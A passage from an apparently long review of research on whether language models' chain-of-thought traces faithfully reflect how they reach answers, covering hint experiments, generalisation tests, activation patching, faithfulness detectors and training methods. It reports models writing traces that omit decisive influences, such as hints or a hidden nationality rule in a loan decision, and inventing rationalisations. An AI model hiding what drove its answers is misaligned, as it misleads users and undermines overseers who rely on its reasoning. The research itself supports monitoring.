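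They also attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it sampled more traces without making any of them longer. In the Anthropic study, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When Arcuschin's team raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The model had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information with the lower limit, but with the higher one it invented reasons for a yes or a no.

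Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that traces which omit a hint still help to produce the answer. They split the hint's effect into two parts, where p is the probability of the hinted answer:

> direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question without hint, original trace)
>
> indirect effect = p(question without hint, hinted trace) − p(question without hint, original trace)

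The "hinted trace" is one the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The metadata hint's effect was mostly direct. These results agree with Macar and colleagues' findings from pasted traces, and they count against the idea that reasoning that omits the hint never affects the answer.

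The reply is therefore strongest against *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where each unstated factor made only a small difference and a fair summary of a decision could leave it out. It partly succeeds against the hint experiments. An omitted hint doesn't show that the written steps had no effect, but the trace still left out what changed the answer, and a user normally sees one trace, not sixteen. The reply barely answers the paired-question results, because the model applies a standard to one question and abandons it for the other.

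Incompleteness explains the loan model's traces least well, because the model's rule would have fitted into one short sentence. The model never gave nationality as a reason, so the number of traces that do (c) is zero. Faithful@k therefore stays at zero however many traces anyone samples. By Zaman and Srivastava's test, such traces are unfaithful and not merely incomplete.

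## Whether the learned procedure holds on unfamiliar problems

A rule applies to every input in its scope, so someone who has learned to subtract the starting time from the finishing time and multiply by the rate can solve a problem about a candle that burns for eleven hours, even if no candle in the practice problems burned for more than five. A model that has only learned what solutions to such problems usually look like should do worse as the problems become less like its training examples. Researchers therefore train a model on one range of problems (in-distribution) and test it on problems outside that range (out-of-distribution).

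Failure on a long problem is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. Moving ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in about 36% of attempts. At 99%, it would almost never do so, despite having learned much about how to move the disks. Success is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show that the written steps guided the answers.

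### Shift ciphers

An early study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), used ciphers to separate rule-following from other influences. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns APPLE into NCCYR. To decode a message, the model has to move each letter back.

A model that follows this rule but sometimes makes mistakes should do worse on larger shifts, because moving a letter back twelve places gives it more chances to go wrong than moving it two. A model that relies on memory should do best at 13, the most common shift in text on the internet. A model that is biased towards likely text should decode an ordinary message more accurately than an improbable one.

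All of these patterns appeared. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but it jumped at a shift of 13 and was substantially higher for probable messages. So a model can apply a rule imperfectly while memory and the plausibility of the answer also affect the result. A single accuracy score would not have separated these effects. However, the study could only estimate how often each shift had occurred in the training text, a problem for any experiment on a commercial model.

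### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by generating all the training text themselves and training transformers on it from scratch. Each problem gives a string of letters, usually four, and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, as in the cipher, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. The network writes the intermediate string and the remaining operation, and then the answer:

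> APPL, F1, F2 → NCCY, F2 → CCYN

The researchers then changed which operations the test required. The last column gives the share of problems on which the whole output was correct.

| Test | Example of training pairs | Example of test pair | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of operations | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One known and one new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
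| Only new operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The two zeros are little evidence about generalization, because neither a network nor a person could work out what F2 means without having seen it before. The new pair of known operations is the real test, and the network failed it almost completely.

The network's mistakes suggest that it had learned "after F2, do F1" rather than "carry out the second operation you are given". Both rules fitted every training example equally well, because F1 came second whenever F2 came first. On the F2 F2 problems, the network always wrote the first step correctly and then nearly always gave a wrong answer. Its 0.01% score also points to the narrower rule. F1 and F2 have the same effect only on strings like ANAN, which both turn into NANA, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the few right answers to such coincidences. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or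 0.006%, have this property, so a network that always did F1 after F2 would score about as well as this one did. Simplicity bias evidently didn't lead it to the more general rule.

A trace can be faithful even when the network fails to generalise. One network, trained only on F1 followed by F2, was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It wrote UHFC, then F2, and answered HFCU, which is the result of applying F2 to UHFC. The trace is invalid because the question asked for F1 again, but it may well show the procedure the network used.

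The same applies to a result that Zhao and colleagues present as evidence of unfaithfulness. Networks trained on F1 then F2 got every answer right when the test reversed the order, but none of their traces was correct. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the networks could write the steps in the familiar order and still reach the right answer. They may also have computed the answer in that order. Altering the intermediate string would have helped settle whether they did. When the researchers replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, which made the order matter, the networks got no traces or answers right in the same test.

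Changes in length were just as damaging. Networks trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one network answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, producing four letters as in its training. Performance improved when the researchers packed the training text into segments in a way that exposed the network to more varied lengths.

They also fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Both then solved every problem with two operations, none with one, and almost none with three (at best 0.26%). Random edits to the question, at a noise level of 5%, lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen's to 10.0%. Zhao and colleagues treat these edits as changes of format, but some deleted letters or operations, which changes the problem itself.

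The paper also offers a theoretical limit on test error:

> test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible error on a problem, Δ measures the difference between the training and test problems on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of training examples. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. If the test contains only problems that could not have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. Every result from a perfect score to complete failure falls within that limit, so it can't explain why the networks failed.

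### What small networks can show

Zhao and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what the networks had seen. Their results show that a transformer can write flawless traces throughout its training range without learning to combine the operations freely. But the training data contained only two operations and strings of one length, so the networks could fit it without learning the broader rule. The results therefore don't show that a model trained on large amounts of varied text has the same weakness.

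The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a network of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The revised paper largely meets this objection, since it includes networks of up to 3 billion parameters, and the larger fine-tuned models failed in similar ways. He also objects that the task is mere computation, with no need to choose between approaches and no chance to backtrack. This matters less for whether a network applies a fixed procedure to new inputs than for claims about reasoning in general. The candle problem requires no backtracking either. Finally, he objects that people also do badly outside their field, and the paper doesn't compare its networks with people.

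The fine-tuned models are a weaker check than they seem. Each was trained on about 3 million examples in one rigid format (24,000 updates of 128 examples each). Such training may teach a model to reproduce the format whatever the question asks, even if it could have done better before.

A tiny amount of new training data, about 0.015%, was usually enough for a network to handle an unseen combination. Zhao and colleagues say this merely widens the range of familiar problems. It could also mean that the network already had most of what it needed and only had to learn that the parts could be combined. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

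### A similar task with the opposite result

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, also trained a model to transform strings of symbols, and their model did generalise. They used five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on short chains of them. The table shows the model's accuracy on chains of different lengths.

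| Training examples | Writes steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single operations | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Chains of three | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of three | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

After training on about 1,660 three-step problems, the model solved most nine-step problems when it could write out the steps, and hardly any when it couldn't. In another experiment, the researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples, so it appeared only in single-step ones. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was removed. If the test problems use the five operations at random, about 87% of them contain the removed one, so a model that couldn't combine it with the others would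 score at most about 13%. Zhao and colleagues' networks couldn't combine operations in this way.

Liang and colleagues explain the result with a different limit:

> error on the final answer ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (sum of the errors on the individual steps)

Here k is the number of tokens in a step, and B is again the largest possible error. The multiplier doesn't grow with the number of steps. A model that applies the same procedure at every step needs only the steps to be familiar, even if a nine-step problem is new as a whole. The written text must also contain everything the next step requires. When the researchers stopped the model from writing out the full list of remaining operations and the current input at each step, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

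Even so, the model applied its procedure less reliably on longer problems. If errors at different steps are independent, 99.3% accuracy on three-step problems implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step, while 79.3% on nine-step problems implies about 2.5%. The drop in accuracy is therefore too large to be explained only by longer problems having more steps where an error can occur.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the training data. Liang and colleagues used more operations, far less fine-tuning, and names such as "Reverse" that the model had already been trained on in ordinary text. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time. Model size can't explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen failed where Liang and colleagues' smaller one succeeded.

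Other studies also suggest that generalisation depends on the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to follow chains of links when the reward depended only on the answer. After training on problems that needed at most four steps, it solved every test problem, including ones that needed up to eleven. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), networks were nearly perfect on the kind of problem they had trained on but did badly on others, especially those of a different depth. Writing a trace almost always helped them generalise.

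*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that next-token training can produce anything from precise step-by-step procedures to statistical pattern recognition, depending on how much of the training text has "de Bruijn structure" (named after sequences that contain every possible short string). The same model may compose exact steps on a well-structured task and fall back on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous. This would fit the mixture in the cipher results.

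### Long puzzles

Researchers often vary the size of a puzzle instead when they test commercial reasoning models, whose training data is secret. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles with simple rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people across a river without leaving certain people together, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

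The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which differed by model and type of puzzle. Models that wrote long traces stayed accurate on larger puzzles than versions of the same models that did not, but they failed too. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, they began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made almost no difference.

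Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as one would expect if the model relied on a learned pattern. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the study as further evidence that reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

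*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote, objected that the tests did not distinguish a limit on output from a limit on reasoning and included puzzles with no solution. It added that a puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. When asked for a program instead of a list of moves, the same models could write one that produced the complete solution to Hanoi.

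Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which need a larger boat. The main results still held. With eight disks, a solution takes 255 moves, but the first error came at around move 40, far below any output limit. River Crossing accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. The Decoder reported that a Spanish team repeated and extended the study and also found that models struggled as complexity rose, but the team attributed many of the failures to the design of the tasks and prompts.

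The program shows that a model can state a rule correctly without being able to carry it out hundreds of times. Small random errors might be enough to explain this. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves with ten disks, whose labels were assigned at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed again, but the curve matched an accumulation of small errors. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a similar explanation because accuracy still collapsed when they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. That removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but not any imprecision in the hidden states, such as Wen and colleagues found when totals were close to a carry.

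If the errors are small and random, repeating each step and taking a vote should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, using separate model calls for each step. The models could evidently apply the procedure throughout the puzzle when software tracked the state and corrected stray mistakes.

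In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2, the best strategy in the prompt. On Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move in puzzles of up to 12 disks. But on larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right almost every time and failed more than half the time at a few positions. Voting couldn't fix these errors because each model kept choosing the same wrong move. With one move per call and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of attempts with 16 pieces on each side but in none with 15.

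Random slips can't explain success at 16 and complete failure at 15. The difficult positions also varied between models, so they aren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. A procedure that fails at particular positions looks more like Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" than like a single rule applied with occasional random errors.

But GPT-5.2 could often find the right move at a difficult position if it started from a neighbouring one. Pushkin and Abbé had the models predict eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, and compared the overlapping predictions wherever single-move answers disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved every attempt at size 15 and 80% at size 17, which takes 323 moves. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at low reasoning effort, and more capable models have since appeared, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of what current models can do.

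### The argument from imitation

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that no amount of success with written steps would require us to credit models with reasoning. A language model learns to continue text in the way its training data would. The instruction to think step by step makes text that resembles a worked solution more probable, and each step the model writes then affects the probability of the answer:

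> P(answer | question, instruction, step 1, …, step k)

On this account, the steps help because solutions of this form often end in correct answers, and the model doesn't need to understand why one step follows from another. Shao and Cheng call this "constrained imitation". Their definition of true reasoning includes combining known concepts in new ways, handling abstract symbols, understanding causes, following logic, and applying principles to problems with a different structure.

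The formula is correct, but it applies to any model that writes steps before an answer. It describes both a network that multiplies the written numbers and one that copies a familiar phrase, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A network can also learn a rule from examples. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only on examples of correct sums, and it learned a general method for adding. To imitate a correct solution to a new problem, a model has to get the new numbers right, and there may be nothing to copy them from. Reinforcement learning is another problem for the argument, because it rewards right answers whether or not the steps resemble anyone's solution.

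Shao and Cheng report no experiments, but their account predicts that models should do poorly on problems with an unfamiliar structure. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Liang and colleagues' model, however, often succeeded on combinations absent from its training data, which counts against imitation as a general account. One could reply that longer chains of familiar operations don't have a new structure. The prediction is hard to refute without a way to say in advance what counts as a new structure.

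They also predict that a model that can add three-digit numbers would fail in a radically different symbol system, because it couldn't derive the system's rules from first principles. A person couldn't do that either without some explanation or examples. A fairer test would let the model experiment, as ARC-AGI-3 does with a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover.

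ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two 2026 models went wrong on that benchmark. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.7 formed a mistaken theory about a timer and kept acting on it. In another, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but then went back to comparing the environment with Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. The imitation account would predict this return to familiar games, but it is harder to explain that way how GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect. Newer models have since replaced both.

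### New mathematics

The imitation account has the most difficulty explaining how a model solves problems that nobody had solved before. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in theoretical computer science had assumed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but according to the hypothesis, the exponent for any method must grow in proportion to n.

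The model found an algorithm that, as Aaronson (2026) reports, takes roughly this long:

> exp(n / √log n)

Because √log n keeps growing, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Lance Fortnow called the result that week's big news in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), and a later post there refers to recent results by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

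The OpenAI model can't have repeated a known solution, because none existed. This rules out the strong form of the imitation claim, that a model can only reproduce solutions it has seen. Even if the model recombined familiar techniques, it may still have been reasoning. Shao and Cheng count the ability to form new combinations of known concepts and rules as part of true reasoning, and human mathematicians also build on known techniques.

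A proof of an open result is still a different kind of evidence from a high score on unfamiliar test problems. A model that has a rule for addition must apply it reliably to new sums, but a model can settle an open problem by succeeding once. If only one attempt in a thousand produced a correct proof, a proof checker could reject the other 999. The refutation therefore shows how far a model can get beyond known solutions, but not how consistently it applies a procedure. A model could prove a new theorem and still have gaps like those in Checkers Jumping.

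The proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Lean checks that each line follows from earlier lines, definitions and accepted theorems, so it would accept the same proof whether the model had derived it systematically, guessed the central idea or tried thousands of variations. This check establishes that the proof is valid, but not whether the model's chain of thought is faithful, because the chain of thought is a separate text and a finished proof normally leaves out the search that led to it.

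Training may not have pushed that chain of thought towards accuracy either. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. A long search for a proof almost certainly needs more successive steps than one forward pass allows, so the text probably did carry intermediate results. But as with the maze models, the words need not describe the actual computation.

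## Why the mechanism is hard to establish and what has been tried

A correct proof leaves open how the model found it, and experiments inside the network often leave that open too. Even a school addition can cause trouble, as Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found at Brown University. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They put its working into a fixed form and filled in 256 different pairs. For 111 + 435, the main part of the trace reads:

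> 111 + 400 = 511
>
> 511 + 30 = 541
>
> 541 + 5 = 546

### Several procedures, one output

The model could get the 541 in at least two ways. It could add 30 to the written 511, or it could ignore the 511 and work back from the question, since 111 + 435 − 5 is also 541. Both methods give the same result on every problem, so we can't tell from ordinary output which one the model uses, just as we couldn't with Quine's schoolboys. Researchers usually test this by changing the written step. If the second line begins with 611 instead of 511, a model that relies on it should write 641.

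GPT-OSS followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time, which would normally suggest that it mostly ignores its own working. But the number 511 appears twice, and the result depended on which mention Kang and colleagues changed:

| Edit | Next sum follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Changing only one mention makes the trace contradict itself, and the model then usually uses another source, probably the original question. When the two mentions agree, the model always uses them, even though 111 + 400 is not 611. The same pattern appears at the end of the trace, which states the total twice. Changing only the second statement never affected the reply to the user, while changing both affected it 99.2% of the time.

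The model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered result at once. Both procedures were evidently active, and the balance between them varied from problem to problem. It may therefore be a mistake to expect a single procedure behind every step.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues suspected that the edit itself made the model stop relying on the step. To test this, they left the text unchanged and swapped in the hidden state for the altered number, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when they made the swap in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original result when they made it earlier or later. This suggests that the first few layers check the number against the rest of the text, and that a swap in the middle layers happens after that check.

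They then recorded which positions the network attended to on 20 other problems, both with and without an edit, and forced these attention patterns onto the edited runs.

| Attention during the edited run | Next sum follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Left free | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |

With its ordinary attention pattern, the model took the number from the written step about three quarters of the time. The edit shifted its attention elsewhere. An answer that stays the same after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the step when it is unedited.

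This was one of the clearest cases. Inserting attention patterns from another run does some damage itself, and at one of the copying steps it made the model follow the altered number less often. But the control with patterns from other edited runs makes it unlikely that damage alone explains the jump to 73.3%.

Interventions can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a mechanism that the network may not normally use. Kang and colleagues took a direction in the hidden states that other researchers had linked to backtracking, treated it as a sign of "doubt", and subtracted it from the edited number's state. The model then followed the edited number 56.6% of the time. However, the average difference between edited and unedited states was almost unrelated to that direction. Removing "doubt" changed the model's behaviour but did not show how the network normally marks a number as suspect,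 and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

Editing a trace also changes the text the model writes after the edit. In one trace for 252 + 175, the researchers replaced an added 100 with 500, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct 427. Of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand, six contained an invented step of this kind, and in 44 the model openly corrected the error. The subtraction of 325 is plainly a rationalisation, but the model had nothing to rationalise in the original trace.

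### What a network holds and what it uses

Reading the hidden states directly would avoid some of these problems, but the states are large. Each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers outputs 2,560 numbers, for a total of 92,160 at every position in the text. The model then writes one of roughly 150,000 tokens, which carries about 17 bits of information. Much of what the network computes is redundant, but a sentence of ordinary length still could not describe all of it.

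It is also hard to tell which of this information the model uses. In the layer experiment, Kang and colleagues took states from runs containing the altered number and inserted them after layer 19. A probe could presumably have read the altered number from those states, but the model still wrote the original sum, probably because later positions had already received the necessary information from earlier layers. The same difficulty arose with Nanda and colleagues' network, which at one point in training contained a general method for adding that did not yet determine its answers.

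Results can also depend on which layers are tested. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed features that were active both in the trace and in the model's prediction, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In two Gemma models this effect shrank in the early and middle layers and recovered towards the end, while in the Qwen models it stayed about the same throughout. Testing only a middle layer could therefore underestimate the effect in Gemma.

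### No answer key

Testing a measure of faithfulness requires traces whose faithfulness is already known. Researchers rarely have these, so they either plant an influence and check whether the trace mentions it, or ask people to judge the trace. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on both kinds of data in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

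When Qwen3-4B processed the traces, Lanham and colleagues' test of cutting a trace short scored 0.537 on traces with planted hints and 0.722 on expert-labelled traces about common misconceptions. A measure based on information gain showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.742 on the traces with planted hints and 0.545 on those about misconceptions. Someone who had validated either measure on one dataset would have had little reason to expect it to fail on the other.

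*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) examines such disagreements more carefully by running an internal causal test and a standard behavioural test on the same items and measuring the gap between the results. Each of its interventions also has a known target answer, and the test requires the model to switch to that answer. A drop in accuracy is not enough, because an intervention could cause one just by disrupting the network.

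Outsiders usually can't see the raw chains of thought of the most capable models. OpenAI has shown users only a summary since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and other leading developers often hide their models' traces too. Outsiders also can't patch these models' hidden states, because they don't have the parameters. The work described below on reading and training traces therefore relies on open models, which are often much smaller.

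### An audit layer by layer

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tried to locate the layers at which a model draws on its trace. They ran a model on a question with reasoning and again on the question without it, then patched hidden states from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning. They recorded how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. At each layer, they calculated a "CoT Mediation Index":

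> CMI = (fall from patching the trace − fall from the control) / (sum of both falls)

For example, falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give a CMI of 0.5. The researchers set CMI to zero when it is negative or when both falls are tiny. They call 1 − CMI "bypass", the part of the answer that supposedly doesn't depend on the trace.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the average CMI was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and 0 for Qwen3-4B. The layers involved ranged from the first three in DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, to the last few in phi-2. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible reasoning while computing the answer some other way, and that training for reasoning matters more than model size.

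The experiments don't support such broad conclusions. The "reasoning" in the StrategyQA prompts consists of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, rather than reasoning the models wrote themselves. The researchers found almost complete bypass on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but those prompts contain no reasoning for the model to use, only the instruction to think step by step. Each test covered only 10 or 20 questions, and the table's rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

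The patches are also questionable because the researchers match the two prompts by token position, even though the shorter prompt goes straight from the question to "Final answer" and the answer. Some of the states they insert into the trace may therefore contain the answer. If such a patch made the answer more likely, the index would count this as no effect.

The method has no labels to validate it against, and a low CMI has more than one explanation. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may read the trace in early layers and carry the result at other positions, in which case patching the trace's positions in later layers would do nothing. On 20 school mathematics problems, DialoGPT's CMI ranged from 0 to 0.868 and tended to be higher when the problem required more computation. This fits the evidence that models depend more on written steps when the problem is hard. But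 the prompts included the worked solution, so DialoGPT could have read the result from the text without doing the calculations.

### Putting hidden states into words

Wang, He and colleagues took a different approach with a detector called VERITAS. It relies on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which other researchers had introduced earlier in 2026 to translate a hidden state into words. Unlike the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, the J-lens first estimates what they would do:

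> word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the hidden state, W is the matrix that turns final states into scores for words, norm is the network's last rescaling step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The matrix J records how small changes to a state at that layer affect the final layer's states at the same and later positions, on average over ordinary text. The lens shows which words a state tends to make the model more likely to write, whether or not it writes them.

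To build the detector, the researchers took questions for which they had both a faithful and an unfaithful trace. They divided each trace into fifths and, at every layer, averaged the difference between the hidden states of the faithful and unfaithful traces. They then used the J-lens to find the words that best matched each difference. The most useful of these "anchors" for one dataset included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". For a new trace, VERITAS measures which anchors appear, where they appear and how they change along the trace and through the layers. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

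On average, it outperformed all the measures the researchers compared it with. Its balanced accuracy was 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best competing method scored 0.655 and 0.644. The comparison with language models as judges is less impressive, because those judges were small and had reasoning switched off.

What VERITAS detects depends on its labels, which came from two sources. BonaFide has 1,016 traces whose answers follow a misleading hint, and a trace is labelled faithful if it acknowledges the hint. FaithCoT-Bench has 1,304 traces that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Neither set of labels is based on the computation that produced the answers. A detector that matched the experts' labels perfectly would therefore repeat their mistakes about what the model had done.

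A more fundamental problem is that VERITAS mostly examines the hidden states of a model that didn't write the trace. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, and the four that wrote the FaithCoT-Bench traces include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internals are not public. The researchers fed the finished traces to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's hidden states. These states may well contain information about the text that a judge misses. But except where a model reread its own trace, they can't show how unfaithfulness developed while the original model was writing, which is what the researchers set out to explain.

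The detector transferred moderately well. A classifier trained on one of FaithCoT-Bench's four subjects kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy on another. These percentages overstate the transfer because guessing scores 0.5. A fall from 0.72 to 0.64, for example, keeps 89% of the score but loses more than a third of the advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on Llama's hidden states and applied to Qwen's kept 81–89%, or roughly 0.56 to 0.60. The anchor words transferred better. When the researchers kept the anchors and retrained the classifier on the new subject, accuracy stayed within 3% of its original level.

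### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Because existing traces are hard to verify, some researchers have tried to train models to write better ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps another model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. This turns the definition of faithfulness in *Position* into a training objective. In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. A good trace therefore shows whether the cue changed the answer.

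When a trace misleads the simulator, the model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite it to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the successful version more probable and the original less probable. This method took two hours to reach a level that reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach.

To score the result, Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

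> G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that never reports a cue scores 0 by this measure, however rare the cues are. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets and by about 35 on the MMLU exam questions. On a test of logical entailment, the simulator detected 87% of the influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains also extended to new cues and new subjects, including medical exams.

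The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least". Accuracy rose by about 2 points on the entailment questions and fell slightly on MMLU. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the original answer also improved, so the model's answers had become more consistent without the traces becoming more informative. Training on one kind of changed question did not help with the other.

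Cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, were another weak point. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on these cues, it learned to disclose their influence on the training questions, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. This difference would be surprising if the model had learned a general ability to report what influences it. It seems more likely that it learned to recognise and report particular kinds of cue.

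The method isn't designed to stop the cue from deciding the answer. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. After training, the trace contains an argument for "yes", then a statement that the model will defer to the user, and ends with "no". The trace now includes the governing rule, which is an improvement for a reader. But Hase and Potts didn't alter the trace to see whether the answer would change too, so they have shown only that the answer became easier to predict.

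### Forcing the answer through the trace

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the network learns from it. Their aim is to strengthen the route from the question through the trace to the answer, and to weaken the direct one. They tried four methods during reinforcement learning:

- Update mask: while computing the update, the answer can't attend to the question.
- Gradient mask: the answer can attend to the question, but training doesn't reinforce that connection.
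- CoT Gradient: only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the changes in the network's parameters.
- FACT: training disturbs the hidden states of the question, so that relying on them directly becomes less useful.

They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hint without mentioning it. With the new methods, the hinted number appeared in the trace far more often. This measure can overstate disclosure, because a trace that works out the right answer without using the hint will usually contain the same number.

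A better test changed the hinted number either in the question or in the trace and compared the effects on the answer:

> balance = (effect of changing the trace − effect of changing the question) / (sum of both effects)

Under ordinary training, the balance became increasingly negative, meaning that the answer depended increasingly on the question rather than the trace. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the balance stayed around zero or above. FACT helped less consistently. This is direct evidence that training can make an answer depend more on the text of the trace, although when the balance is near zero, the question still has about as much influence as the trace.

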